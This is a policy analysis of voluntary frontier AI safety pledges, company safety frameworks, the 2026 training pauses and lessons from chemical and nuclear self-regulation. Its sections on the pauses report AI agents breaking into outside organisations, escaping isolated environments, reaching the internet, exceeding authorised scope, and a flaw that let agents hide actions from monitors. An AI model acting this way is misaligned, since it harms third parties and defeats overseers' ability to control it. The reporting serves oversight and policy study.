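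The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, has eight numbered paragraphs:

1. Assess the risks of a model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards.
3. Explain how safeguards will keep risks within those thresholds.
4. Set out what the company will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, do not develop or deploy the model.
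5. Keep improving the methods for doing all this.
6. Assign responsibility and enough resources inside the company.
7. Tell the public how the company is carrying out the commitments, with some exceptions.
8. Explain what part outsiders such as governments and academics play, if any.

Companies also agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy that shows how they meet these commitments, before the next AI summit in France. They may change their approach if they publicly explain why. They may also withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal more commercial secrets than the benefit to society justifies. They should still share the withheld details with trusted parties such as their home governments, but again only "as appropriate".

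Publishing a framework by a fixed date is the easiest of these promises to check. In March 2025, the month after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of the documents, showed seven signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Nvidia, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. By December 2025 Nvidia had published one but the other six still had not, according to METR. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on its devices. That left 12 of the 20 companies with the kind of framework they had promised, including all the largest American developers. The six without one were mostly Chinese companies and others from outside the United States, so the commitments had less reach in practice than the list of signatories suggested.

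The Midas Project, a watchdog group, applied a stricter standard. It checked whether each company had delivered every component of the promise and graded them. In its February 2025 report, ten of the original 16 companies fell short. They included Mistral, Meta and xAI, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-minus. These grades depend on judgement, particularly about whether a threshold is specific enough to count, but they help identify companies that publish a document with little in it.

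In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%. A low score is evidence of a weak framework rather than a broken promise, because the criteria require much more than the Seoul text does.

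### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Besides publishing a framework, which they need to do only once, the Seoul signatories agreed to report on the capabilities and limitations of each new model. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, under the label "experimental". It did not publish a model card, which describes a model and its safety tests, until mid-April. That card was short, and Google published a fuller report at the end of the month.

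In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone rigorous safety checks, some of them by UK AISI and other outside testers.

The Seoul text gives some support to both sides. Google had agreed to report publicly on its models and to explain what part outsiders played in assessing them. But the text sets no deadline for either, so Google could argue that a report published weeks after release was good enough. Its reply about testing did not really answer the complaint, which was mainly about what it had told the public and when. The "experimental" label is also a poor excuse, since the public could still use the model. A safety report is much less useful once people are exposed to the risks it describes,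 so even if Google met the wording of the commitment, it defeated much of its purpose.

### Testing one Seoul promise

When the UK government announced the Seoul commitments, it highlighted the most dramatic one. In the fourth paragraph, companies promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep risks below their thresholds.

Suppose that Halden, the invented American company from earlier, has signed the commitments. Its framework describes one intolerable risk, a model that could help someone with a biology degree make a known pathogen. Halden's newest model can do this unless safeguards stop it. Whether Halden keeps its promise depends on what it does next, but outsiders may not learn enough to tell.

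| What comes to light | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Halden publishes test results showing that no safeguard works, and cancels the model | Kept | Halden gave up a product, and outsiders can see why |
| An internal memo shows that Halden thought its safeguards were inadequate but released the model anyway | Broken | Halden went against its own assessment |
| Halden releases the model after judging the safeguards adequate, and outsiders get round them within a week | Unclear without the test records | Halden may have made an honest mistake or may have tested carelessly |
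| Halden raises its threshold, publishes its reasons and then releases the model | Kept to the letter | The text allows a company to change its approach if it explains the change |
| Halden releases the model with a statement that the risks are acceptable | Impossible to judge | Nobody outside can compare the risk with the threshold |

The last case is the hardest to address, because Halden would have to reveal more before anyone could accuse it of breaking the promise. The clearest proof of a breach is a record of what the company believed at the time. Outsiders normally see such records only through a leak, a lawsuit or an auditor with access to internal files. According to the Seoul text, it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the text doesn't assign that assessment to anyone outside the company.

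Halden could make the promise much easier to check without revealing dangerous details. It could define the threshold by a particular test, send the results to UK AISI before release and publish a summary. If it then raised the threshold just before a launch, the change would at least be obvious.

A developer whose models never come near a threshold keeps this promise without giving anything up. A long period without a known breach may therefore mean that companies are behaving well, that their thresholds are too high, or that nobody outside the companies has seen evidence of a breach.

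### From New Delhi to the Accord

The AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 did little to strengthen these promises. A group of developers, including Indian companies, agreed to the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They would share anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use AI, to help governments plan for changes in jobs and skills, and would improve the testing of their models in different languages and cultural settings. The testing has some bearing on safety, because safeguards that work in English can fail in languages with less training data. But neither commitment includes a threshold for dangerous capabilities or a promise to hold back a model.

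Trump signed the next major safety pledge, the Accord, on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed the White House and Seoul commitments and taken part in the Bletchley session.

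The one-page Accord opens with the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. It then lists four "layers of controls and audits", which The Western Journal quotes in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

Under the first, each company will set up controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. The controls apply during training and deployment, and cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That requirement covers incidents like the summer's hacking, and is one of the few promises in these pledges that a victim could show a company had failed to keep, although companies could still argue that a single failure is not a breach.

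The second layer is an internal team, which will make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. The third is an independent outside auditor or evaluator, which will assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". This assessment is narrow because the company decides what it intends, so an auditor could truthfully report that a weak control was working as designed. The fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors, which will oversee the controls, receive reports from the internal team and the auditor, and make sure that any problems are fixed.

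The remaining clauses are looser. The companies will meet to establish standards and best practices. As the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but the companies say they are committed to them whether or not a law requires it.

Kumari noted in *US AI accord* that the Accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. It also gives the companies no deadlines. The internal team and the auditor send their reports to the company's own board, and the companies did not promise to show them to the government or the public. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

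The Accord commits each company to an outside audit, whereas the Seoul commitments asked companies only to explain what part outsiders played, if any. But the Accord is weaker on dangerous models. The Seoul signatories promised not to develop or deploy one, at least in an extreme case, while none of the Accord's four layers commits a company to delaying or cancelling anything. The Seoul promise still applies to companies that signed both, though it is voluntary.

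### The dates agreed in December

On 3 December, officials from SI Force, the White House task force on AI, met the companies to set dates for some of these steps. SpaceX attended in place of xAI, which it now owns. Reuters reported most of the White House's statement. Some of the wording on technical controls comes from *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, which quoted that part at greater length.

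| Step | Date | The White House's wording | The least that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | 31 December 2026 | The companies "agreed to" form one | Giving existing staff the job |
| Outside auditor | 31 December 2026 | They "agreed to" hire one | A signed contract, with no work yet done |
| Technical controls | 31 December 2026 | They "agreed to announce" a "roadmap and timeline" | A published plan with distant dates |
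| Minimum internal standards | 31 January 2027 | They "committed to having in place" such standards | A short document that each company writes for itself |
| Board committee meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | They "will aim to have" the committee meet | An attempt to arrange the meeting |

If a company only aims to hold a meeting by 31 January, rather than agreeing to, it can miss the date and still say it kept its word, provided that it tried. Outsiders have no good way to tell how hard it tried. Lawyers often prefer this wording when the result depends on events outside their client's control, and that can be reasonable, since a developer can't guarantee, for example, that a new safety method will work. But a company almost completely controls whether a committee of its own board meets within two months, so it is hard to see why this promise needed the softer wording.

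The commitment on technical controls has also become less immediate. In September the companies said they would implement controls, and in December they agreed to announce when they would do so. That may be sensible, since monitoring a model throughout its training is difficult and a realistic timetable is better than a false claim to have finished. But a company could meet every new deadline before its controls work.

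An auditor hired on 31 December would have only a month to examine a company before the board committee was due to meet, so at that first meeting directors will probably have to rely mostly on what the company's own staff tell them.

Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be specific, fit each company's role and allow the public to verify them, for example through a progress report six months later. The December dates make the commitments more specific, but public verification is still weak. Outsiders will be able to check the roadmap because the companies have agreed to announce it, but the White House's statement, as reported, does not require them to name their auditors, publish their standards or confirm that their boards have met. As of early December, none of the deadlines has arrived, so nobody can yet say whether the companies are keeping the Accord.

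The timing may still put some pressure on the companies. Jay Clayton, who chairs SI Force, has said that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", and his task force is considering mandatory incident reporting, according to MeriTalk. It has 120 days from 4 October, until 1 February 2027, to send its recommendations to Trump. The last of the Accord's deadlines falls the day before, so a company that misses one would strengthen the case for binding rules just as the task force finishes its advice.

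## Companies' own safety frameworks and the pauses of 2026

The safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul are the closest thing most frontier developers have to rules on dangerous models. Each company writes its own thresholds, runs most of its own tests and decides whether a model has passed. It can also change the rules, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it removed its promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. In the following months, OpenAI paused training twice and shelved a release, partly for reasons largely unrelated to its written thresholds.

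### How a framework works

Most frameworks follow the same steps. The company names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold, tests new models against it, adds safeguards to any model that crosses it, and then decides whether to release the model. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes these steps in unusual detail.

One of its thresholds concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crossed this threshold if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use such a weapon. Anthropic first checked whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one it had tested in full. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines training compute with improvements in method, or six months of accumulated refinements. If so, Anthropic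 ran more thorough tests and would treat the model as having crossed the threshold unless the company could show that it was far enough below. Putting the burden of proof on the company is sensible, because a poor test can miss a dangerous skill.

A model above the threshold needed safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the model's weights from criminals and other non-state attackers. The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decided whether the safeguards were good enough. Before going ahead, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. Outside experts could comment but could not stop a release.

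### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out this level for Astra, which it was about to release. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the rating and gave the evidence. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it made a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the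 software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and used two previously unknown flaws.

Experts also tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra built an attack that escaped the browser and ran commands on the computer as soon as someone opened a file. It found a way for an ordinary user to take full control of the operating system, too.

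The rating still required judgement, because the first condition refers to "many" well-protected systems, while the expert tests that OpenAI described involved one browser and one operating system. OpenAI read the condition cautiously, but a company in more of a hurry could have cited the word "many" to keep the model at High.

OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards covered both malicious users and a model acting without permission. In tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That left separate detection systems to catch the other 8.5% of requests to Astra. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks with tempting opportunities to break into surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The results are encouraging, but OpenAI designed the tests and ran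 them on its own models.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. The Critical rating therefore delayed Astra and limited what most people could do with it, but did not stop its release. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It also warned that the safeguards might interrupt ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

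OpenAI also decides when to widen access. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, to selected customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI rated this model Critical too, but planned to offer it within weeks to every approved customer of Daybreak Red, its programme for authorised security work. OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, which is a good reason to give it to defenders. But OpenAI did not need any outsider to agree that its vetting of customers was strict enough.

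### How Anthropic changed its pause rule

In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic wrote that its safety levels required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not put the ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it could use quicker measures that gave the same level of assurance. Failing that, it would withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was ready.

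Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, commits Anthropic to a delay in only two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It must then delay until it matches them.

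One careless rival with a comparable model is therefore enough to free Anthropic from both promises. The new conditions also omit the weapons threshold. Anthropic still says it will maintain its ASL-3 protections against amateurs making chemical or biological weapons, but it no longer promises to stop if those protections prove inadequate.

Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" when competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*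 reported that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the new version did not weaken the safeguards Anthropic already used. The new version did turn some future safeguards, including a demanding standard for protecting model weights, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also agreed to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify them. Outside reviewers must see an almost complete version if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information.

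Critics were mostly angry about the broken promise. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some have concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company as the mast bound Ulysses when he passed the Sirens. The commenter said those employees had also urged them to hold Anthropic to it.

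Anthropic's worry about racing is reasonable, but its old policy already addressed it. A footnote in version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In version 3.0, Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it dropped its promise before it needed the exception.

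The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must propose any change to the policy, and the board must approve it in consultation with the trust. Anthropic only has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect. It revised the policy four more times by 8 July, according to the changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Some changes strengthened oversight, such as letting the trust request an outside review and approve the reviewers. In another change, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, which does not commit it to pausing. In July Anthropic clarified that a model would not cross the research threshold if AI tools were only offsetting a slowdown elsewhere, even if progress would have been far slower without them.

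In an earlier change, on 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Eight days later it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3. Anthropic argued that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, rather than from a few employees stealing the weights. That may well be right, but outsiders had little time to question it before the launch.

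OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind was vaguer, warning in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. One developer's release of a high-risk system without comparable safeguards could therefore lead all three companies to loosen their rules.

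### Grading the frameworks

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, which grades AI companies. For the December 2025 edition, it collected public documents and survey answers from eight companies and sorted the evidence into 35 indicators. A panel of independent experts then graded each company in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ overall, and Google DeepMind received a C. The other five, xAI, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, all received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction.

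The top of the institute's ranking resembles that of Stelling and colleagues, who also put Anthropic first. Their study is a better guide to the documents themselves, because the institute's overall grade also covers matters such as current harms and information sharing. But both sets of scores predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy and the pauses of 2026, so they don't reflect Anthropic's weaker promise or what the companies did when their own models caused trouble.

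### What the companies stopped

| Case | What stopped | For how long | Trigger | What outsiders could confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks; the largest planned run waited until 28 August | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's possible Critical rating | The break-in, but not the length of the pause |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk training | Several weeks | Followed its disclosure that its models had breached three organisations during tests | The company's account is the main evidence |
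| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, ending on 1 October | A model in training reached the internet | Weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, but not the pause itself |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | A public release planned for October | OpenAI still described it as held back on 18 November | Internal tests found that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | That the release did not happen, but not the test results |

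OpenAI's summer pause was narrower than headlines suggested. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, but restored some of this work fairly quickly. The two-week pause applied only to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, for the latest models intended for release. OpenAI delayed its largest planned run but continued smaller training runs and evaluations, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

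The pause still led to changes in OpenAI's monitoring. Before the break-in, OpenAI had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. Experts estimated that investigating the break-in cost $4 million to $15 million in computing, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

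Anthropic at first took a different public position, saying on 14 August that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But in a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it disclosed that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. The two statements are compatible, since a company can stop its riskiest training without stopping work on a whole model. Neither of the two situations in which Anthropic's policy promises a delay had been announced, so the company seems to have chosen these steps without its written commitments requiring them.

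OpenAI's September pause was broader and shorter. On 20 September, a research model got limited access to the internet through a configuration error in the system that looks up internet addresses, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and an employee began reviewing the alert three minutes later, as Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reported. The company then stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents look for other ways out.

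According to an OpenAI statement quoted at length in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found several weaknesses, escaped from isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI said that it had fixed these weaknesses and found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. It resumed training on 1 October but did not tell the public until 23 October.

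The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published the results of a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems that they had conducted earlier in the year. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The review shows that outsiders can find serious problems when a company gives them access, but it doesn't confirm what OpenAI stopped or whether its systems were safe when training resumed.

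Even a company's computing suppliers would struggle to confirm a training pause, because the company can use the same chips to serve customers or run smaller experiments. A cancelled release is much easier to see. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held the model back to meet its safety standards. Giving up an expected product launch is stronger evidence of restraint than pausing training that outsiders cannot see.

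OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved, which a threshold based on capability alone would miss. Its capability thresholds did not stop the model, and it had already released one Critical model by limiting access and adding safeguards. OpenAI has been rewriting its Preparedness Framework since August, and now requires stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended. It also prepares "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe enough for its next use. OpenAI's own safety group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

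## Why companies keep or break voluntary promises

No regulator could have ordered OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra or stopped Anthropic from withdrawing its promise to pause. What a company stands to gain and lose is a useful starting point for predicting whether it will keep a promise that nobody can enforce.

### A model of compliance

A company that cares only about money keeps a promise when

c < p(R + qL)

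Keeping the promise costs the company c, for example in revenue lost by delaying a model. If the company breaks the promise, outsiders see the breach with probability p, and R is the resulting damage to its reputation. A visible breach leads to a new law with probability q, and that law would cost the company L.

Halden, the invented American developer, has promised to delay any model whose safeguards are not ready. In this illustration, a delay would cost Halden $300 million, and outsiders would notice a breach half the time. A noticed breach would do $100 million of damage to its reputation and might bring a new law, which would cost it another $2 billion. Let q be the managers' estimate of the probability that a noticed breach brings the law. Halden keeps its promise if 300 < 0.5 × (100 + 2,000q), which requires q to be above 0.25. If the managers' estimate is lower, they will release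 the model.

| How likely outsiders are to see a breach (illustrative) | p | Chance of a law needed to keep Halden honest |
|---|---|---|
| An auditor with access to internal records catches most breaches | 0.8 | Above 0.14 |
| The original example | 0.5 | Above 0.25 |
| Only a leak or a lawsuit would reveal a breach | 0.2 | Above 0.70 |
| Breaches nearly always stay secret | 0.1 | Even a certain law is not enough |

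Disclosure therefore makes a weak threat of legislation more effective. Vague wording in a promise weakens it, as in the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, because outsiders who can see what a company did may not be able to tell whether it broke the promise.

If a government rules out legislation, q falls to zero and Halden risks only its reputation. Halden then expects to lose $50 million by breaking a promise that costs $300 million to keep. Better disclosure wouldn't make the promise worth keeping, because even a breach that everyone sees would cost Halden only $100 million. The government can still ask companies for promises, but it has given up its main way of making them keep the expensive ones.

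The threat also has to depend on what the company does. If Halden expects Congress to pass a law anyway, it gains nothing by behaving well, so q is how much a breach would raise the chance of a law. A government can raise q by saying in advance which breach would trigger which bill. British ministers could have done this by publishing their short testing bill and promising to introduce it as soon as a developer withheld a model from UK AISI.

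Companies also differ in how much they fear a law. Anthropic has written its own bill, and a national law that replaced a patchwork of state rules might save some developers money. For such companies L is small or even negative, so the threat of a law gives them little reason to keep a promise. The model also leaves out employees who would resign over a broken promise and executives who think they should keep their word. These people can matter a great deal, but a government can't count on them after a change of management.

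### How a threat gains or loses force

Economists worked out much of this logic for pollution. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a regulator and a polluter negotiating an agreement under the threat of legislation. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) extends this to a whole industry that must meet a joint target or face an emissions tax. In that model, some companies still take part even though others can leave the work to them. A voluntary scheme can therefore survive free riders, but the participating companies bear the full cost of meeting the target.

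Companies can also try to weaken the threat of legislation. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* models the chance of a law as dependent on a contest between green and polluter lobby groups. In this model, a voluntary agreement that improves welfare still emerges, and it is more efficient than the pollution quota it replaces. This is a good argument for voluntary schemes, but a regulator can usually measure pollution more easily than the safety of an AI model.

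Lobbying is still a worry because it can make breaking a promise cheaper than keeping it. Suppose that q starts at 0.3, so Halden would rather spend $300 million on keeping its promise than face an expected loss of $350 million. If $20 million of lobbying reduces q to 0.2, the expected loss falls to $250 million. Lobbying and then breaking the promise would therefore cost Halden $270 million, which is $30 million less than keeping it.

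The threat of regulation can disappear, as it did for American power companies. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, political opposition blocked federal and state regulation of toxic coal ash. The Environmental Protection Agency stepped back, and the utilities relied on their trade group's voluntary plan. By 2008 they had little reason to fear a binding rule. That year a dam in eastern Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash, though a binding rule might not have prevented the accident.

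One government's refusal to legislate does not always reduce q to zero. An American developer that expects no legislation from Congress may still worry about laws from California or Brussels. This is another reason the fight over preemption matters. A weak federal law that overrode state laws would also remove the threat of stronger state laws.

### The chemical industry's promise

Responsible Care is the best-studied case of self-regulation without penalties. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted the programme in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members had to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no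 iron fist". The association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the codes when King and Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

King and Lenox used the emissions reports that US law requires from factories to study 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. King and Lenox found no evidence that members then improved faster than non-members, and some of their estimates showed members improving more slowly. That gap was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for fixed differences between companies or plants, so the evidence that the programme slowed improvement is weaker than the evidence that it failed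 to speed it up.

Toxic emissions across the industry fell by almost half over the period, so members could have credited the programme for the progress. Only the comparison with non-members showed that the programme had probably contributed little. AI companies' safety records need the same kind of comparison.

Later studies of Responsible Care suggest that membership increased pollution but reduced accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3%. A second method, which matched members with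 similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants.

One likely explanation is that companies have their own reasons to prevent accidents, which stop production, injure staff and make the news, whereas routine pollution mostly harms other people. If frontier AI follows the same pattern, voluntary promises will do more to prevent conspicuous failures, such as an agent breaking into another company's systems, than to stop a company from quietly shortening its safety tests.

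Research on other voluntary environmental programmes is just as divided. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite studies that found such programmes effective, others that found no benefit, and two, both on Responsible Care, that suggested harm. The effects are hard to measure because companies choose whether to join. A company may volunteer because it had already planned to cut pollution, or because its record is bad and it wants protection from critics.

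Responsible Care became stricter in 2005, when it began requiring every member to obtain third-party certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. Most of today's AI pledges are closer to the earlier version, which Gamper-Rabindran and Finger warn against copying.

### Why nuclear operators policed each other

American nuclear operators built a much stronger system. In December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Another accident anywhere could have closed all their plants. Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, told other utility executives in a speech that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's detailed 1994 case study, takes its title from that speech and calls INPO's self-regulation a success.

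INPO inspects every nuclear site about once every two years. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill described teams of around 20 people, two-thirds of them on loan from the industry, who spend two weeks at a plant. INPO grades each site from one to five and reads out the grades to all the utilities' chief executives in a private room. An executive whose plant gets a four has to explain it on the spot. The industry's mutual insurer also charges less to insure plants with better grades, and a utility that left INPO would probably lose its insurance.

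Peer pressure alone did not always work. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including employees asleep on the job. Letters, meetings and more inspections failed to fix them. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then ordered the plant to shut down, and an INPO panel condemned the company's plan for restarting it. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. INPO supplied the expertise and much of the pressure, but the NRC had the power to close the plant.

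INPO's secrecy complicates the case for disclosure. INPO first circulated its reports within the industry, and Rees found that it softened the wording to avoid embarrassing utilities. It later gave each report only to the plant's owner, and James Ellis, its chief executive, said this led to franker discussions. The campaign group Public Citizen compared 56 INPO reports with the NRC's own and concluded that the NRC had failed to act on problems INPO had raised, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*. Inspectors may learn more when their reports are confidential, but the public then has to trust the regulator to act on the findings.

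Taylor and Wolak (2012) report in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* that the risk of unplanned shutdowns fell after Three Mile Island, most of all at the plants where it had been highest, as one would expect if peers put pressure on the worst performers. But they also credit tighter federal oversight, mergers that put more plants under experienced operators, and pricing rules that rewarded reliability. Because every operator belonged to INPO, researchers can't compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did. The case for INPO is persuasive, but the evidence of its separate effect is weaker than its admirers suggest.

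### How frontier AI compares

In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King later concluded that successful programmes discipline members through outside pressure or the threat of regulation, evaluate compliance impartially and give members a forum for changing the rules. The nuclear power industry had all three, along with some advantages that AI developers lack.

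| Condition | US nuclear operators | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Few companies | 26 utilities around 2010 | A handful, but split between rival countries |
| Shared losses from one company's accident | Reputation, insurance and liability | Mainly reputation |
| Inspection by peers | About every two years | None |
| Little profit in cutting corners | Yes, while regulators set electricity prices | No |
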